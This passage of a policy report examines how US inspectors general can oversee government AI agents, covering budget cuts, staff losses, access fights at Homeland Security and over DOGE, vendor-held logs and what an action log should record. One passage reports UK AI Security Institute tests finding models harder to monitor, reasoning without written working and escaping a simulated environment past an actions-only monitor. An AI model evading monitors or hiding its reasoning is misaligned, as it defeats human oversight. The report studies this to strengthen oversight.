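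The budget office has not treated every OIG this way. In OpenOMB's *Office of Inspector General*, the apportionment for Veterans Affairs' OIG releases all $266.5 million across the four quarters of 2026.

### The proposed cuts for 2027

The president's 2027 budget would give cabinet departments' OIGs an average of 12% less than they received in 2024. According to Piper's figures, the Interior and Justice OIGs would each lose 28% and Commerce 21%, while Defense would lose 6%, State 4%, and Health and Human Services 2%.

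The White House's proposed budget would cut 85 employees and $8.1 million of contracted help from the Department of Homeland Security's OIG, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The same budget would increase the department's funding by 5.7%, on top of more than $190 billion from a 2025 law. The White House concedes in its budget documents that the staff cuts "will impact the OIG's capacity to perform oversight".

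Piper calls the cuts "systematic, not random", because the five OIGs with the steepest combined reductions in money and staff had all lost their IGs, and none had a nominee pending. The State Department doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has no confirmed IG either, yet its proposed cut is among the smallest. An acting IG may also be worse at defending a budget, which would produce the same pattern without anyone planning it.

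Congress has not let OIG funding fall on average since 2024, and it rejected many of the president's proposed cuts to agencies for 2026, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget*. In August 2026 the Partnership was still urging Congress to do the same for 2027. Flat funding protects OIGs only partly, because it pays for fewer people each time salaries rise.

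Supporters of IGs usually defend their budgets by pointing to the return. The Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit, told Government Executive that each dollar spent on IGs in 2024 yielded $18. Much of that return is potential savings, which may depend on agencies following the IGs' advice. An IG who has to justify the budget by its return also has a reason to avoid some of the audits most needed for AI agents. An audit improves the figure if it finds that claimants kept $10 million they weren't owed, but not if it finds that an AI agent wrongly demanded $10 million from people like Dana, because the government has to give that money back.

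### Fewer staff and fewer reports

A president can shrink an OIG without help from Congress by freezing hiring, paying people to resign and leaving posts empty. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) used government personnel data to measure the result, and found that the average cabinet department's OIG had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024.

The Partnership calculated the falls in output already described, 15% for audits and 25% for investigative reports, from the OIGs' twice-yearly summaries. Eleven departments published fewer audits and two published more. The three OIGs that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

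| OIG | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

The Partnership's explanation is that a shrinking office drops investigations first because OIGs can mostly choose which ones to open. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. In all three offices, reports fell roughly twice as fast as staff, and the office that lost the fewest people had the biggest fall in reports. The most productive people may have been among those who left, or there may have been another cause. At Education, where audits fell by 66%, the department had also withheld documents and canceled interviews, according to House Oversight Democrats (2025).

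The 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 is another likely cause. It took up almost a quarter of the six months the Partnership measured. Some OIG staff probably kept working, but the shutdown alone could explain a good part of the fall. The Partnership considered how much the shutdown delayed the summaries, but apparently not how it affected the number of audits the offices finished.

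The choice of 2020 to 2024 for comparison also matters, because OIGs had extra work and money during the pandemic. According to the Treasury Department, its OIG received $35 million in 2020 to oversee a single relief law. The department's entire regular request for the office in 2026 was $47.16 million. Some of the later fall at Treasury may reflect the end of temporary work.

The Partnership acknowledges that its counts don't reflect what the reports contain, but it sees little reason to think that OIGs have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. It revised its audit figures for Veterans Affairs after feedback about which reports to count.

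The figures may understate the damage because audits are slow. GAO's audit of AI at the IRS, for example, ran from April 2024 to March 2026. Many of the audits that OIGs published in early 2026 must have begun before most of the staff left, so the gap left by audits not started in 2025 may not appear until 2027.

### Hiring people who can examine an AI system

A smaller OIG could still examine an AI agent if it had a few people who understood data and software. By law, IGs hire their own staff, but the administration's hiring freezes have also covered OIGs. The Education Department's OIG told House staff in May 2025 that departures had "decimated" the leadership of its technology services and that it had fewer auditors than at any time in decades.

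Contractors can fill some of the gap, but they are easy to cut. Homeland Security's OIG would lose $8.1 million that pays contractors for work such as digital forensics, data analytics and IT engineering. According to the White House's documents, this work would shift to a "limited federal workforce", but the same budget would cut that workforce by 85 people.

Sharing specialists makes sense for a small OIG that could never justify its own data scientist. CIGIE's pandemic committee already offers shared analytics. But one decision by the budget office can stop a shared service for everyone, as Hannibal Ware, a former IG, warned in CBS News' *Trump administration to defund federal watchdog council*. The committee's platform was also built to trace misspent money, and someone who is good at spotting a fake business loan won't necessarily know how to test why an AI agent ignored Dana's payslip.

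The IRS shows how hard it is to replace technical staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the agency's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and that its AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A hiring freeze stopped the IRS from using its special authority to hire data scientists directly. These people worked for the agency, not its IG, but their departure makes the IG's job harder because fewer people are left to catch problems early or explain to an auditor how a system works.

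OIGs can also use AI. One skilled auditor with a good model could probably review more of an agent's action logs than a whole team reading by hand. Losing specialists is therefore worse than losing the same number of generalists, because an OIG needs people who can tell when its own AI is wrong.

### Floors, direct requests and set-asides

A budget floor is a legal minimum for an OIG's budget. GAO's own IG wants one for fiscal 2027 because GAO is due to get a new head, and the support the office had under the previous one "is not assured", according to GAO Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress, September 1, 2025 through March 31, 2026* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Who Watches the Watchdog?* (2026) reported that GAO's current leaders support a floor and that the IG repeated the request in the autumn. A floor works well against an agency head who wants to cut the office's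 budget. It protects the office less as the agency automates, because a budget that was adequate for auditing caseworkers may not pay for people who can audit the AI agents that replace them.

The IG could also send a budget request straight to the legislature. Under US law, Congress already sees the IG's original total. A direct request would also let Dana's IG explain what the $2 million was for before the agency head could remove it. This would cost almost nothing, though Congress could still refuse the request.

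A set-aside gives the OIG a fixed share of some other spending, so its budget grows with that spending without anyone having to request an increase. A set-aside based on the agency's AI spending, the obvious choice for AI oversight, would raise very little money. The IRS estimated that its two main AI units spent just over $58 million on AI in fiscal 2024, so a 1% set-aside would raise about $580,000. Homeland Security's OIG would save $18.5 million by losing 85 people, or about $218,000 each. At that rate, $580,000 would pay for fewer than three auditors.

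The IRS said its estimates left out certain staff costs that could add more than 30%. Adding 30% brings the set-aside to $754,000, enough to pay about three and a half auditors. The agency had 126 AI uses in June 2025, so each auditor would cover about 36. Two of the 126 uses make decisions without prior human review. One pauses refunds when it detects possible identity theft, and the other decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the agency had flagged as at risk of identity theft.

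If a watchdog's budget is a fixed percentage of what an agency spends on making decisions, it shrinks when automation makes those decisions cheaper. Suppose an agency replaces caseworkers who cost $100 million a year with an AI agent that costs $5 million. The agent decides on the same benefits for the same people, but a watchdog that receives 1% of the cost now gets $50,000 a year instead of $1 million. If the vendor then halves its price, the watchdog's budget halves too.

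The number of decisions is a flawed base for the watchdog's budget. The IRS's chatbots and voice bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, and a charge of 10 cents per session would pay for 11 auditors. But sessions had risen about fivefold in a year, and most were presumably people asking questions. A formula that counts a question about a form the same as a frozen refund would put the auditors in the wrong place. An agency could also choose what to count as a decision, because an agent may take dozens of steps in a single case.

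Basing the set-aside on the money at stake would fix the problem with trivial questions, but it would undervalue people who don't have much. Ten thousand demands for $1,200 each, like Dana's, add up to $12 million. A set-aside of 0.1% would yield $12,000, enough for about three weeks of one auditor's time, and a single dispute with a large company could yield as much. The formula would also set aside nothing for decisions that move no money, such as when an agent detains someone or wrongly closes a case in which the agency owed someone money.

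Counting the people whose cases a high-impact system handles is probably better than either. This count excludes trivial questions, doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes, and gives Dana the same weight as a millionaire. But the agency shouldn't do the counting alone. GAO found that the IRS's inventory of AI uses left out several tools that help build criminal cases.

Even this base would only loosely match the amount of audit work. With a random sample of about 400 cases, auditors can estimate an agent's error rate to within five percentage points, whether the agent handled a hundred thousand cases or ten million. The cost of auditing depends more on how many different systems the agency runs and how often it changes them than on the number of cases. A formula therefore works best as a minimum, enough to keep a small technical team at any OIG whose agency runs high-impact AI. The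 IG would ask Congress directly for anything more.

None of these protections would have kept CIGIE open, because the budget office stopped its money at the last step. Congress could prevent this by making OIG and CIGIE money available automatically on the first day of the fiscal year. The budget office already releases money automatically under temporary funding laws, and a footnote to CIGIE's November 2025 apportionment mentions funds released this way. A law making this change should also exempt OIGs from hiring freezes. Otherwise, Dana's IG could receive the full $2 million and still be unable to hire anyone.

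## The right to see records and systems

Money and staff are of little use to an IG who can't see what an AI agent did. Dana's file, the blurry photo of her payslip, and the agent's summary of it are stored on systems owned by the agency or one of its contractors, and either may prefer to keep them private.

### What the law promises

Under the Inspector General Act, the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees § 406* entitles every inspector general (IG) to "timely access to all records" and other materials that are available to the agency and relate to its programs, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The IG does not have to give a reason, and decides which investigations and reports are "necessary or desirable".

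Congress can limit this right, but only in a law that expressly mentions the IG. A law that just tells an agency to keep medical records confidential doesn't limit the IG's access. Under a separate rule, the attorney general can withhold federal grand jury evidence from every IG except the Justice Department's own.

The other main exception lets the heads of certain agencies that handle security matters limit the IG's work. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees § 417* lets the secretary of homeland security stop the IG from carrying out an audit or seeing information if the work requires sensitive material on subjects such as intelligence, undercover operations or ongoing criminal investigations. The secretary must find that stopping the IG is necessary to prevent disclosure, preserve national security or avoid a "significant impairment" of U.S. interests. The secretary then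 has seven days to give the IG written reasons, and the IG has 30 days to send them to Congress with a response. The U.S. Code gives the Treasury secretary a similar power, and the energy secretary can withhold nuclear and intelligence material.

This exception could cover much of what AI agents do in enforcement. An agent that assembles a case against a suspected smuggler is working on an ongoing criminal investigation, so the secretary might be able to block an audit of that agent. The main safeguard is that the secretary has to do so in writing and Congress finds out.

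### The fight over "all records"

Before 2016 the Act gave IGs access to "all records" but did not include the word "timely" or the phrase about other laws, as the older text in OpenJurist's *5 USC Appendix 6* shows. In 2010 the FBI's lawyers began to argue that the Act did not entitle IGs to every record. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely agreed with them in July 2015. It concluded that the Act's general wording did not override specific laws protecting wiretaps, grand jury evidence and credit reports. The department could still share these records for many of its IG's reviews, but its own officials would decide which reviews qualified.

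The opinion had some basis, since Congress had written careful lists of who could see wiretap and grand jury material, and IGs were not on them. But it let the department under review decide whether the review justified handing over the evidence. Congress rejected that arrangement in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016, which added the current wording. Since then, agencies have not been allowed to refuse an IG access because of a confidentiality law that doesn't mention IGs.

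The 2016 Act, which refers to records and "other materials", also doesn't say whether an IG can log in to a live database or has to accept a copy. This question hardly mattered when records were on paper, but it is now central to the most serious access dispute in years.

### Homeland Security's eleven refusals

On March 2, 2026, Joseph Cuffari, the IG for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told congressional leaders that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. The accusation was surprising because President Trump had nominated Cuffari in his first term and spared him in the dismissals of January 2025. Cuffari's letter, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (2026), lists eleven denials of access involving Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Transportation Security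 Administration (TSA) and the department's intelligence office. The table gives six examples.

| System | What happened | Effect, according to the IG |
|---|---|---|
| ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database | ICE revoked about ten years of access in November 2025, at CBP's request | The office lost data it had used for numerous audits and for planning new ones |
| Database of people cleared to see secrets | The department revoked investigators' standing access in September 2025 | Separate requests cause delay and can reveal who is under investigation |
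| BorderStat, on border crossings | CBP refused direct access | Auditors can't assess whether the data are complete or reliable |
| Secure Flight, on air passengers | TSA provided extracts only | Auditors couldn't validate the extracts |
| Unified Immigration Portal, on arrests and detentions | CBP offered predefined extracts only | The office can't spot new risks as they emerge |
| Counterintelligence case database | The intelligence office blocked access | A criminal investigation and an audit lack evidence they need |

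In December 2025 Cuffari asked Secretary Kristi Noem to intervene. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied in a January letter that Cuffari's office would have to justify its requests under a framework of "six distinct variables". Cuffari called the framework "manufactured and confusing" and pointed out that none of it came from the Inspector General Act. Percival also wrote that any complaint to Congress would be in "bad faith", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Inspector General launches investigations into ICE CBP* (2026).

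Noem defended the department before a House committee two days after Cuffari's letter. She said that he could see anything if he provided a "scoping memo" describing what he was looking for, and that he wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department". QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he’s been ‘systematically obstructed’* (2026), a reprint of a story from The Hill, also reports the department's argument that anyone who sees classified data must have a need to know, and that much of the data on its classified servers belongs to other agencies.

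The argument doesn't fit the facts Cuffari describes, even for classified records, where it is strongest. Two of the denials concern secret programs owned by intelligence agencies outside the department. Those agencies had already approved his office's access, and Homeland Security's intelligence office only had to give a formal briefing, but it refused. One of those refusals is holding up a review of how the Secret Service handled intelligence about threats before the July 2024 attempt to kill Trump. In the counterintelligence case, the department had promised access if the director of national intelligence authorized it. Cuffari obtained the authorization in September 2025 but still didn't get access.

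The demand for scoping memos is reasonable for audits, and Cuffari says his office already gives written notice of each audit's subject, scope and objective. But in a criminal investigation, he says, the department's conditions would have exposed details to people who might be connected to the allegations. Mark Greenblatt, the former Interior Department IG, told The Hill that he had never heard of an IG providing such a memo for an investigation.

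Percival's worry about "fishing expeditions" has slightly more merit. Cuffari denies asking for "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to every system. But he requested access to the immigration portal for general risk assessments, not for a particular audit, and he complained that extracts ruled out "real-time analytics". The request was broad, but it was proper because an IG who must name a suspicion before looking will mostly find problems that someone has already reported.

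The department could have avoided much of this argument by invoking the secretary's security power and giving its reasons in writing. Cuffari says no secretary has ever sent him such a notice. Percival repeatedly reminded his office that the power existed and in January asked for a list of every active audit, inspection and criminal investigation, according to NBC News' *DHS warned its independent watchdog that Noem can kill its investigations* (2026). Percival said Noem needed the list to judge whether she might use the power. This has some logic, since a secretary can't stop an investigation she doesn't know about. But the power covers only work that needs sensitive information, and a complete list would tell the department's leaders about investigations they had no right to stop, including any into themselves.

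Noem left office that March. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, has encouraged staff to cooperate with the IG, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Kristi Noem’s humiliation sealed in sweeping DHS purge*. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Chief Mullin Says He Canceled Most Contracts Left by Noem* (2026) reports that Mullin let existing contracts go ahead pending IG reviews. The IG's office had paused about 85% of its audits and reviews during a lapse in the department's funding. In the summer, it opened new ones on deaths in ICE detention and on how the department reassigned senior executives under Noem.

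The tone has clearly improved, but it is not publicly known whether ICE has restored access to its enforcement database. On November 4, 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) also accused the department of "repeated refusal to cooperate" with their own requests and set a new deadline of December 2.

### GAO's audit of DOGE

While Homeland Security was limiting its IG's access to databases, the administration was opening databases to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative with teams inside agencies. An executive order of January 20, 2025 created DOGE and told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems. Members of Congress asked GAO to check whether the teams had protected the data.

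After 18 months examining six agencies, GAO could not determine what DOGE teams were able to do in the agencies' systems, according to its *DOGE* (2026). Four agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems but didn't provide enough information to show whether the teams could, for example, view personal information or change data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about access at all. Some of the gaps were small, such as at the Education Department, which supplied security rules signed by five of its six team members but ignored repeated requests for the sixth.

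The agencies gave several reasons. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO could audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. This objection looks weak because the law also lets GAO begin evaluations on its own initiative. Other agencies cited lawsuits or the sensitivity of the information, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained of an "undue burden". GAO replied that none of this reduced its right to the records and that it had routinely obtained the same kind of information in earlier audits.

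Because the records are missing, the public can't tell whether DOGE misused anything. GAO got a much clearer answer at the National Labor Relations Board, where it could read the sign-in logs and use them to establish that DOGE staff had not used the board's systems between mid-April and late July 2025. If the board had only told GAO this in a letter, GAO would have had to take its word for it.

### What an extract leaves out

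A data extract is a copy of selected records that the agency prepares and hands over. Its weakness is that auditors can check every record in it and still not know which records are missing.

Suppose Dana's agency has an AI agent that handled 50,000 cases in March. The IG asks for all of them, and an analyst at the agency runs a query for cases marked "final". The query misses 3,000 cases that the system changed to "under review" after people complained. The IG receives the other 47,000 and finds mistakes in 470, an error rate of 1%. If half of the missing cases also contain mistakes, the true rate is almost 4%, even though nobody has lied and nothing in the extract looks wrong.

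Extracts can also omit whole types of information. A spreadsheet of Dana's case might include the agent's summary that she gave no evidence but omit the photo she attached. An auditor reading the spreadsheet would probably agree with the agent.

Auditors can check an extract against a record that the agency's analyst didn't prepare, like a mailing company's count of the letters it sent. This works for demands, but a wrongly closed case may produce no letter to count. Standing access, the right to query the agency's system directly without a new request for each case, is better because auditors write the query themselves and can see which categories it leaves out. They should also save a dated copy of the results, because live data change and the agency may later dispute what the system contained.

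Standing access also keeps the agency from knowing which cases the auditors are examining. If the IG has to request Dana's file by name, the office that runs the agent can correct her debt before the auditors arrive and call the error an isolated mistake. Standing access also saves time, which matters more as decisions get faster. Cuffari's office first asked for the counterintelligence database in April 2025 and was still waiting eleven months later. An agent that handles 10,000 cases a month would have finished 110,000 in that time.

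Even with standing access, overseers can see only what the system has kept. If the action log doesn't record that an agent opened a photo, they can't find that out by querying the system.

### Records that a vendor holds

Many agencies will rent their agents. The company that supplies Dana's agency may run the agent on its own computers, and may rent the language model from another company. The agency might see only a screen with a summary and a button.

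The inspector general (IG) has a right of access to materials "available to" the agency, so the purchase contract partly determines what the IG can see. If the contract lets the agency retrieve the AI agent's logs, they count as available and the IG can demand them. If the logs belong to the vendor, the IG has a weaker claim and may need a subpoena. IGs can subpoena companies, and a federal court can enforce the order, but a subpoena can't recover data the vendor has already deleted. If a vendor keeps logs for only 30 days and a complaint takes four months to reach the IG, the relevant logs will be gone.

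It is much easier to settle this before the agency signs. A contract for an agent that affects benefits or enforcement should include at least these terms:

- The agency owns the logs of its cases, and the vendor keeps them for as long as people can appeal, even if the contract ends.
- The IG and GAO can query the logs and test the agent directly, without going through the agency's program staff.
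- The vendor tells the agency before it changes the model or its instructions, and keeps the old version available for testing.
- The same terms bind any company that supplies the underlying model.

A vendor's objection that auditors would learn its trade secrets gives an agency little legal ground to refuse its IG. The federal Trade Secrets Act punishes officials who disclose a company's secrets without authority, but it doesn't mention IGs, so it doesn't meet the test Congress set in 2016 for limiting an IG's access. The Act does limit what an IG can publish, and section 406 leaves such limits in place.

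The commercial worry is more reasonable. An agent's detailed instructions can be valuable to a competitor and can help a fraudster get past the agent. But auditors rarely need the model's numerical weights, which are the most valuable secret. They need to know what the agency told the agent to do, which version the agency used and how the agent responds to test cases. They could examine the most sensitive material on the vendor's premises. An agency should not accept a clause that lets the vendor veto publication of an error rate, because how often the government wrongly bills people is not the vendor's secret.

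Some vendors may charge more or decline to bid because of these terms, and a small agency has less bargaining power than the Pentagon. Standard terms for the whole government would help, since a vendor could not then use one agency's weaker terms to bargain with another.

### Limiting the privacy and security costs

Every additional person with a login can leak data, misuse it or lose a password. At the Treasury, for example, a DOGE team member who was supposed only to view payment data mistakenly got temporary rights to create, change and delete it in one system, according to MeriTalk's *GAO DOGE access to Treasury payment systems created IT security risks*. GAO found no sign that the person changed anything. An employee also sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. GAO traced this partly to security controls that the Treasury's payments bureau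 had not fully put in place.

An IG's staff could make the same mistakes. Auditors' accounts should therefore be read-only, and each should belong to a named person and expire when that person changes jobs. The data should stay on the agency's systems where possible. Most work on error rates doesn't require names, so the system can hide them until an auditor has a reason to look at an individual. Hiding names would not have hampered an audit of Dana's agent, since the auditors would have needed her payslip and pay dates much more than her name.

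Someone also has to check that auditors don't misuse their access, for example by looking up their neighbors. The agency's security team shouldn't do this, because the agency could learn from the searches what the auditors suspect. A different IG's office could review the search records, and the agency would see only that an authorized account had logged in. If the agency detects signs of a break-in, it should be able to suspend an account at once, but it should have to explain the suspension to the IG in writing within a day or two.

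The Inspector General Act exempts IGs' computerized comparisons of records from the usual privacy rules on matching data between agencies. The exemption is useful because it lets an IG compare an AI agent's debt calculations with payroll records on a large scale. But it also weakens privacy protection, so much of the restraint has to come from the IG's own rules, which should be public.

### What an IG can do about a refusal

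An IG can't subpoena the agency, because section 406 requires "procedures other than subpoenas" for getting records from federal agencies. If the agency unreasonably refuses a request, the IG's first step is to report the refusal to the agency's head. This can work when a middle manager is blocking access, but it is close to useless when the head supports the refusal. When Cuffari appealed to Noem, he received a letter from her lawyer.

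The next step is to tell Congress. Cuffari's letter led to a Senate inquiry and awkward questions for Noem at a public hearing, but there is no report that he regained access to the ICE database. Reporting to Congress also depends on the IG's willingness to do it, and Cuffari's record is mixed. In July 2022, in a letter about the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, he told the committees that the Secret Service had erased text messages (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). According to POGO's *DHS watchdog nixed alert to Congress about purged January 6 texts*, he had decided the previous autumn not to alert Congress to the Secret Service's resistance, although his lawyers had drafted a six-page warning. A fixed deadline would remove this discretion. For example, if an agency hasn't granted access within 30 days, the IG should have to tell Congress and, unless secrecy prevents it, the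 public.

A court order would be stronger, but the Act doesn't expressly let an IG sue the agency. The government would probably argue that the president should settle disputes between two parts of the executive branch, and *Slaughter* would support that argument. GAO is in a better position because federal law allows its head to sue agencies for records. When GAO sued in 2002 over Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a judge dismissed the case because GAO lacked standing, which requires the party suing to have suffered a sufficient injury of its own. In 2017, Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue. Even a good case may take too long to be useful if the AI system changes every few months.

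Congress can also use its control over spending to secure access. It barred the Justice Department from using its 2015 funds to deny its IG timely access to records, but the department's lawyers concluded that the ban did not override the confidentiality laws. Such a ban is hard to enforce anyway, because refusing access costs almost nothing. Running an AI agent does cost money every month, so Congress could prohibit spending on any high-impact system whose records the IG can't see, unless the agency head has formally invoked a legal exception. Agencies could put the same pressure on vendors through contracts that withhold payment until the logs arrive.

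Cutting off the agent could also cut off the people who depend on it, especially if the agency no longer has enough caseworkers to take over. Congress could reduce that risk by first stopping only the agent's harmful actions. During the dispute, the agent could keep approving benefits but couldn't send anyone a demand for $1,200.

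## AI records, complaints and whistleblowers as evidence

A caseworker who stops a benefit leaves notes and can answer an auditor's questions about the case a year later. An AI agent is a poor source for such answers, because the agency may have replaced the model by then, and a model can give a plausible but false explanation of an old decision. The record therefore has to contain the information an auditor would otherwise have got by questioning the caseworker.

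### What an action log should contain

Suppose that this time the agent doesn't send Dana a demand. It stops her May payment of $1,200 instead, to recover the supposed overpayment for March. To reconstruct that decision, an auditor would need these seven items:

| Item | Question it answers | Entry in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which system handled the case? | Version 4.2, in use from April 3 to May 9 |
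| Instructions | What had officials told the agent to do? | "If an attachment is unreadable, continue with the information available" |
| Data seen | What information reached the model? | A payroll total of $1,900, Dana's letter, and a photo from which the software extracted no text |
| Actions, with times | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Opened the payroll file for March but not January, wrote to Dana, summarized her reply, stopped the payment |
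| Permissions | What could the agent do without approval? | Send letters, but not stop payments |
| Approvals and overrides | Who checked the decision, and what did they look at? | A caseworker approved the stop after 11 seconds without opening the photo |
| Notice | What did the agency tell the claimant? | A letter of April 27 stating that she had "provided no evidence" and had 30 days to appeal |

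With all seven, the auditor could probably work out in an afternoon what happened. The software couldn't read the photo of Dana's payslip, officials had told the agent to continue anyway, and the caseworker trusted the agent's summary. Because the agent was following instructions, the same thing has probably happened to other people who sent blurry photos, and the auditor can now search for them.

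Each missing record would hinder the audit in a different way. If the agency hasn't kept the instructions, the mistake will look like the model's, and the agency might buy a better model, give it the same instruction and go on stopping payments. If there is no record of the data the model received, the auditor will find the photo in Dana's file and may assume that the agent checked it and found it unconvincing. Without a record of the model's version, nobody can rerun the case on the same system or tell which other claimants' cases that version handled.

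The list of actions shows that the agent never opened the January payroll file, where a gap in Dana's pay would have supported her story. Without this list, the auditor couldn't even tell whether the agent, a caseworker or another program stopped the payment. If the list of permissions were missing, the auditor could see that a caseworker approved this stop, but not whether the agent needed the approval, so the agent may have stopped other payments without it.

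The last two items concern people. If the log doesn't cover approvals, the agency can truthfully say that a caseworker signs off on every stopped payment, and nobody can show that the sign-off took 11 seconds. Overrides matter too, because cases where caseworkers disagreed with the agent are a good place to start looking for its mistakes. Without a copy of the notice, the auditor can't tell what Dana knew. The notice didn't mention that her photo was unreadable, so she had no reason to send a clearer one.

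The software around the model should write the log automatically, to storage that neither the agent nor the program's staff can edit. Copies of payslips in the log would attract thieves. The agency can limit that risk by leaving documents where they are and logging a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text isn't a sufficient record, because a model can reach an answer without writing down how and can leave things out of what it writes. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the tests, one recent model could solve mathematics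 problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while earlier models could do this only for problems that would take up to about six minutes.

An agency should still keep the reasoning, because actions alone can also mislead. In another of the institute's tests, a monitor given only the agent's actions missed 45% of one model's attempts to escape from the weakest simulated environment. If Dana's agent had written "photo unreadable, continuing", the auditor would have known where to look first and could have confirmed from the data the model received that the photo was unreadable.

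### What agencies actually keep

IGs have begun to check agencies' AI records and have found gaps that arise well before the AI is applied to an individual case. In September 2026 the Treasury's IG for tax administration reported on how the IRS checks the data behind its high-impact AI. Four of the five use cases the IG reviewed had no testing documents, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting or standardizing the checks.

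The IRS may well have done the checks, and five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency. But without records, an auditor can't tell whether a test was done. The IRS agreed to standardize and document its checks and says it has already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it already runs. The budget office's policy had generally required those assessments by April.

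A watchdog relies largely on the agency's use-case inventory to learn which systems exist. GAO reported in March 2026 that 65 of the IRS's 126 AI uses were exempt from public reporting because they were either too sensitive or research and development. An IG can still read the internal list, but the public can look up fewer than half.

The internal list was also unreliable. GAO found at least one fault in each of 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic details of their status, such as whether the system was in operation. Some systems were missing. IRS officials didn't know that ID.me, a contractor, used AI to verify taxpayers' identities. Criminal investigators said they might have left tools out because an entry would reveal too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO replied that they could file a brief entry and keep the details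 in a separate list.

The IRS stopped reviewing the quality of entries in early 2025 because it had lost so many of the staff who did the reviews. As of May 2025, it also had no plans to search its existing contracts for AI. It has since agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and a new policy in February 2026 restored expert review of high-impact uses.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventories of its AI uses for 2021 through 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. FedScoop reported that the agency had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since at least 2021. GAO recommended that the SBA write procedures for meeting the reporting requirements.

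In September the SBA's own IG found that the new inventory was incomplete too. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that it left out a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the IG that the pilot wasn't high-impact, although it could flag loans as potentially fraudulent. The IG disagreed and is probably right, since M-25-21 presumes that fraud detection is high-impact. Agencies also have to include pilots in their inventories.

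The SBA accepted all six of its IG's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The IRS's AI policy already has a rule that could help with such disputes. It provides for a second review whenever an official decides that a presumed high-impact use isn't one, and the reviewer can override the decision.

Logs help oversight only if they reach the people who should read them. The tax IG found that one IRS system for tracking equipment had never sent its audit trails to the agency's central repository, which limited the security staff's ability to spot misuse. According to MeriTalk, this happened partly because people didn't know that the system existed or that its audit trails belonged in the repository. The system didn't use AI, but an AI agent's logs could fail to reach reviewers in the same way.

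Few rules set out which records an agency must keep for each case. The seven practices that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI don't include an action log. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence developers must keep. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but the EU has delayed its high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Few of the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied had logging requirements specific to AI.

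### Hotlines and whistleblowers

An IG who doesn't know a system exists can't ask for its log, so the first evidence of a problem often has to come from a person. Every OIG takes complaints from employees, contractors and the public, usually through a hotline with a phone number and an online form. For each complaint, staff open an investigation, pass the matter to the agency or close it. By law, the IG may not name an employee who complains unless the employee consents or disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation.

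Federal law also forbids an agency to punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to the public. An employee who is punished anyway can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates reprisals, and can eventually take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably fire the leaders of both bodies at will, so the protection may be weakest for someone who reports a program the president cares about.

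The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, studied almost 2,000 fraud cases for its 2024 global report. Tips exposed 43% of them, about three times the share that internal auditors found. Roughly half of the tips came from employees. Most of the cases were outside government, so the figures don't show how many IG investigations begin with a staff report. The cases also involved people stealing, and a colleague's theft is easier to recognize as wrongdoing than an AI agent's misreading of a payslip.

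Reports from staff are most valuable when the official record is false. In 2014 Sam Foote, a doctor who had recently retired from the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, said publicly that the hospital was hiding how long patients waited. The IG for Veterans Affairs then confirmed that 1,700 veterans were waiting for appointments but were not on the official waiting list, so an auditor who checked only the list would have missed them.

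A hotline for wrongdoing doesn't suit many of an AI agent's errors. A caseworker who notices that the agent ignores blurry photos may see this as a nuisance and just fix the cases that reach her. Even if she calls, "gross mismanagement" is a hard standard to meet, and she can't be sure that the law protects her. Agencies could give staff a button for marking an agent's mistakes and send a copy of every report to the IG. Staff could then report mistakes without accusing anyone, and 300 reports about photos would be hard to dismiss as one employee's grudge.

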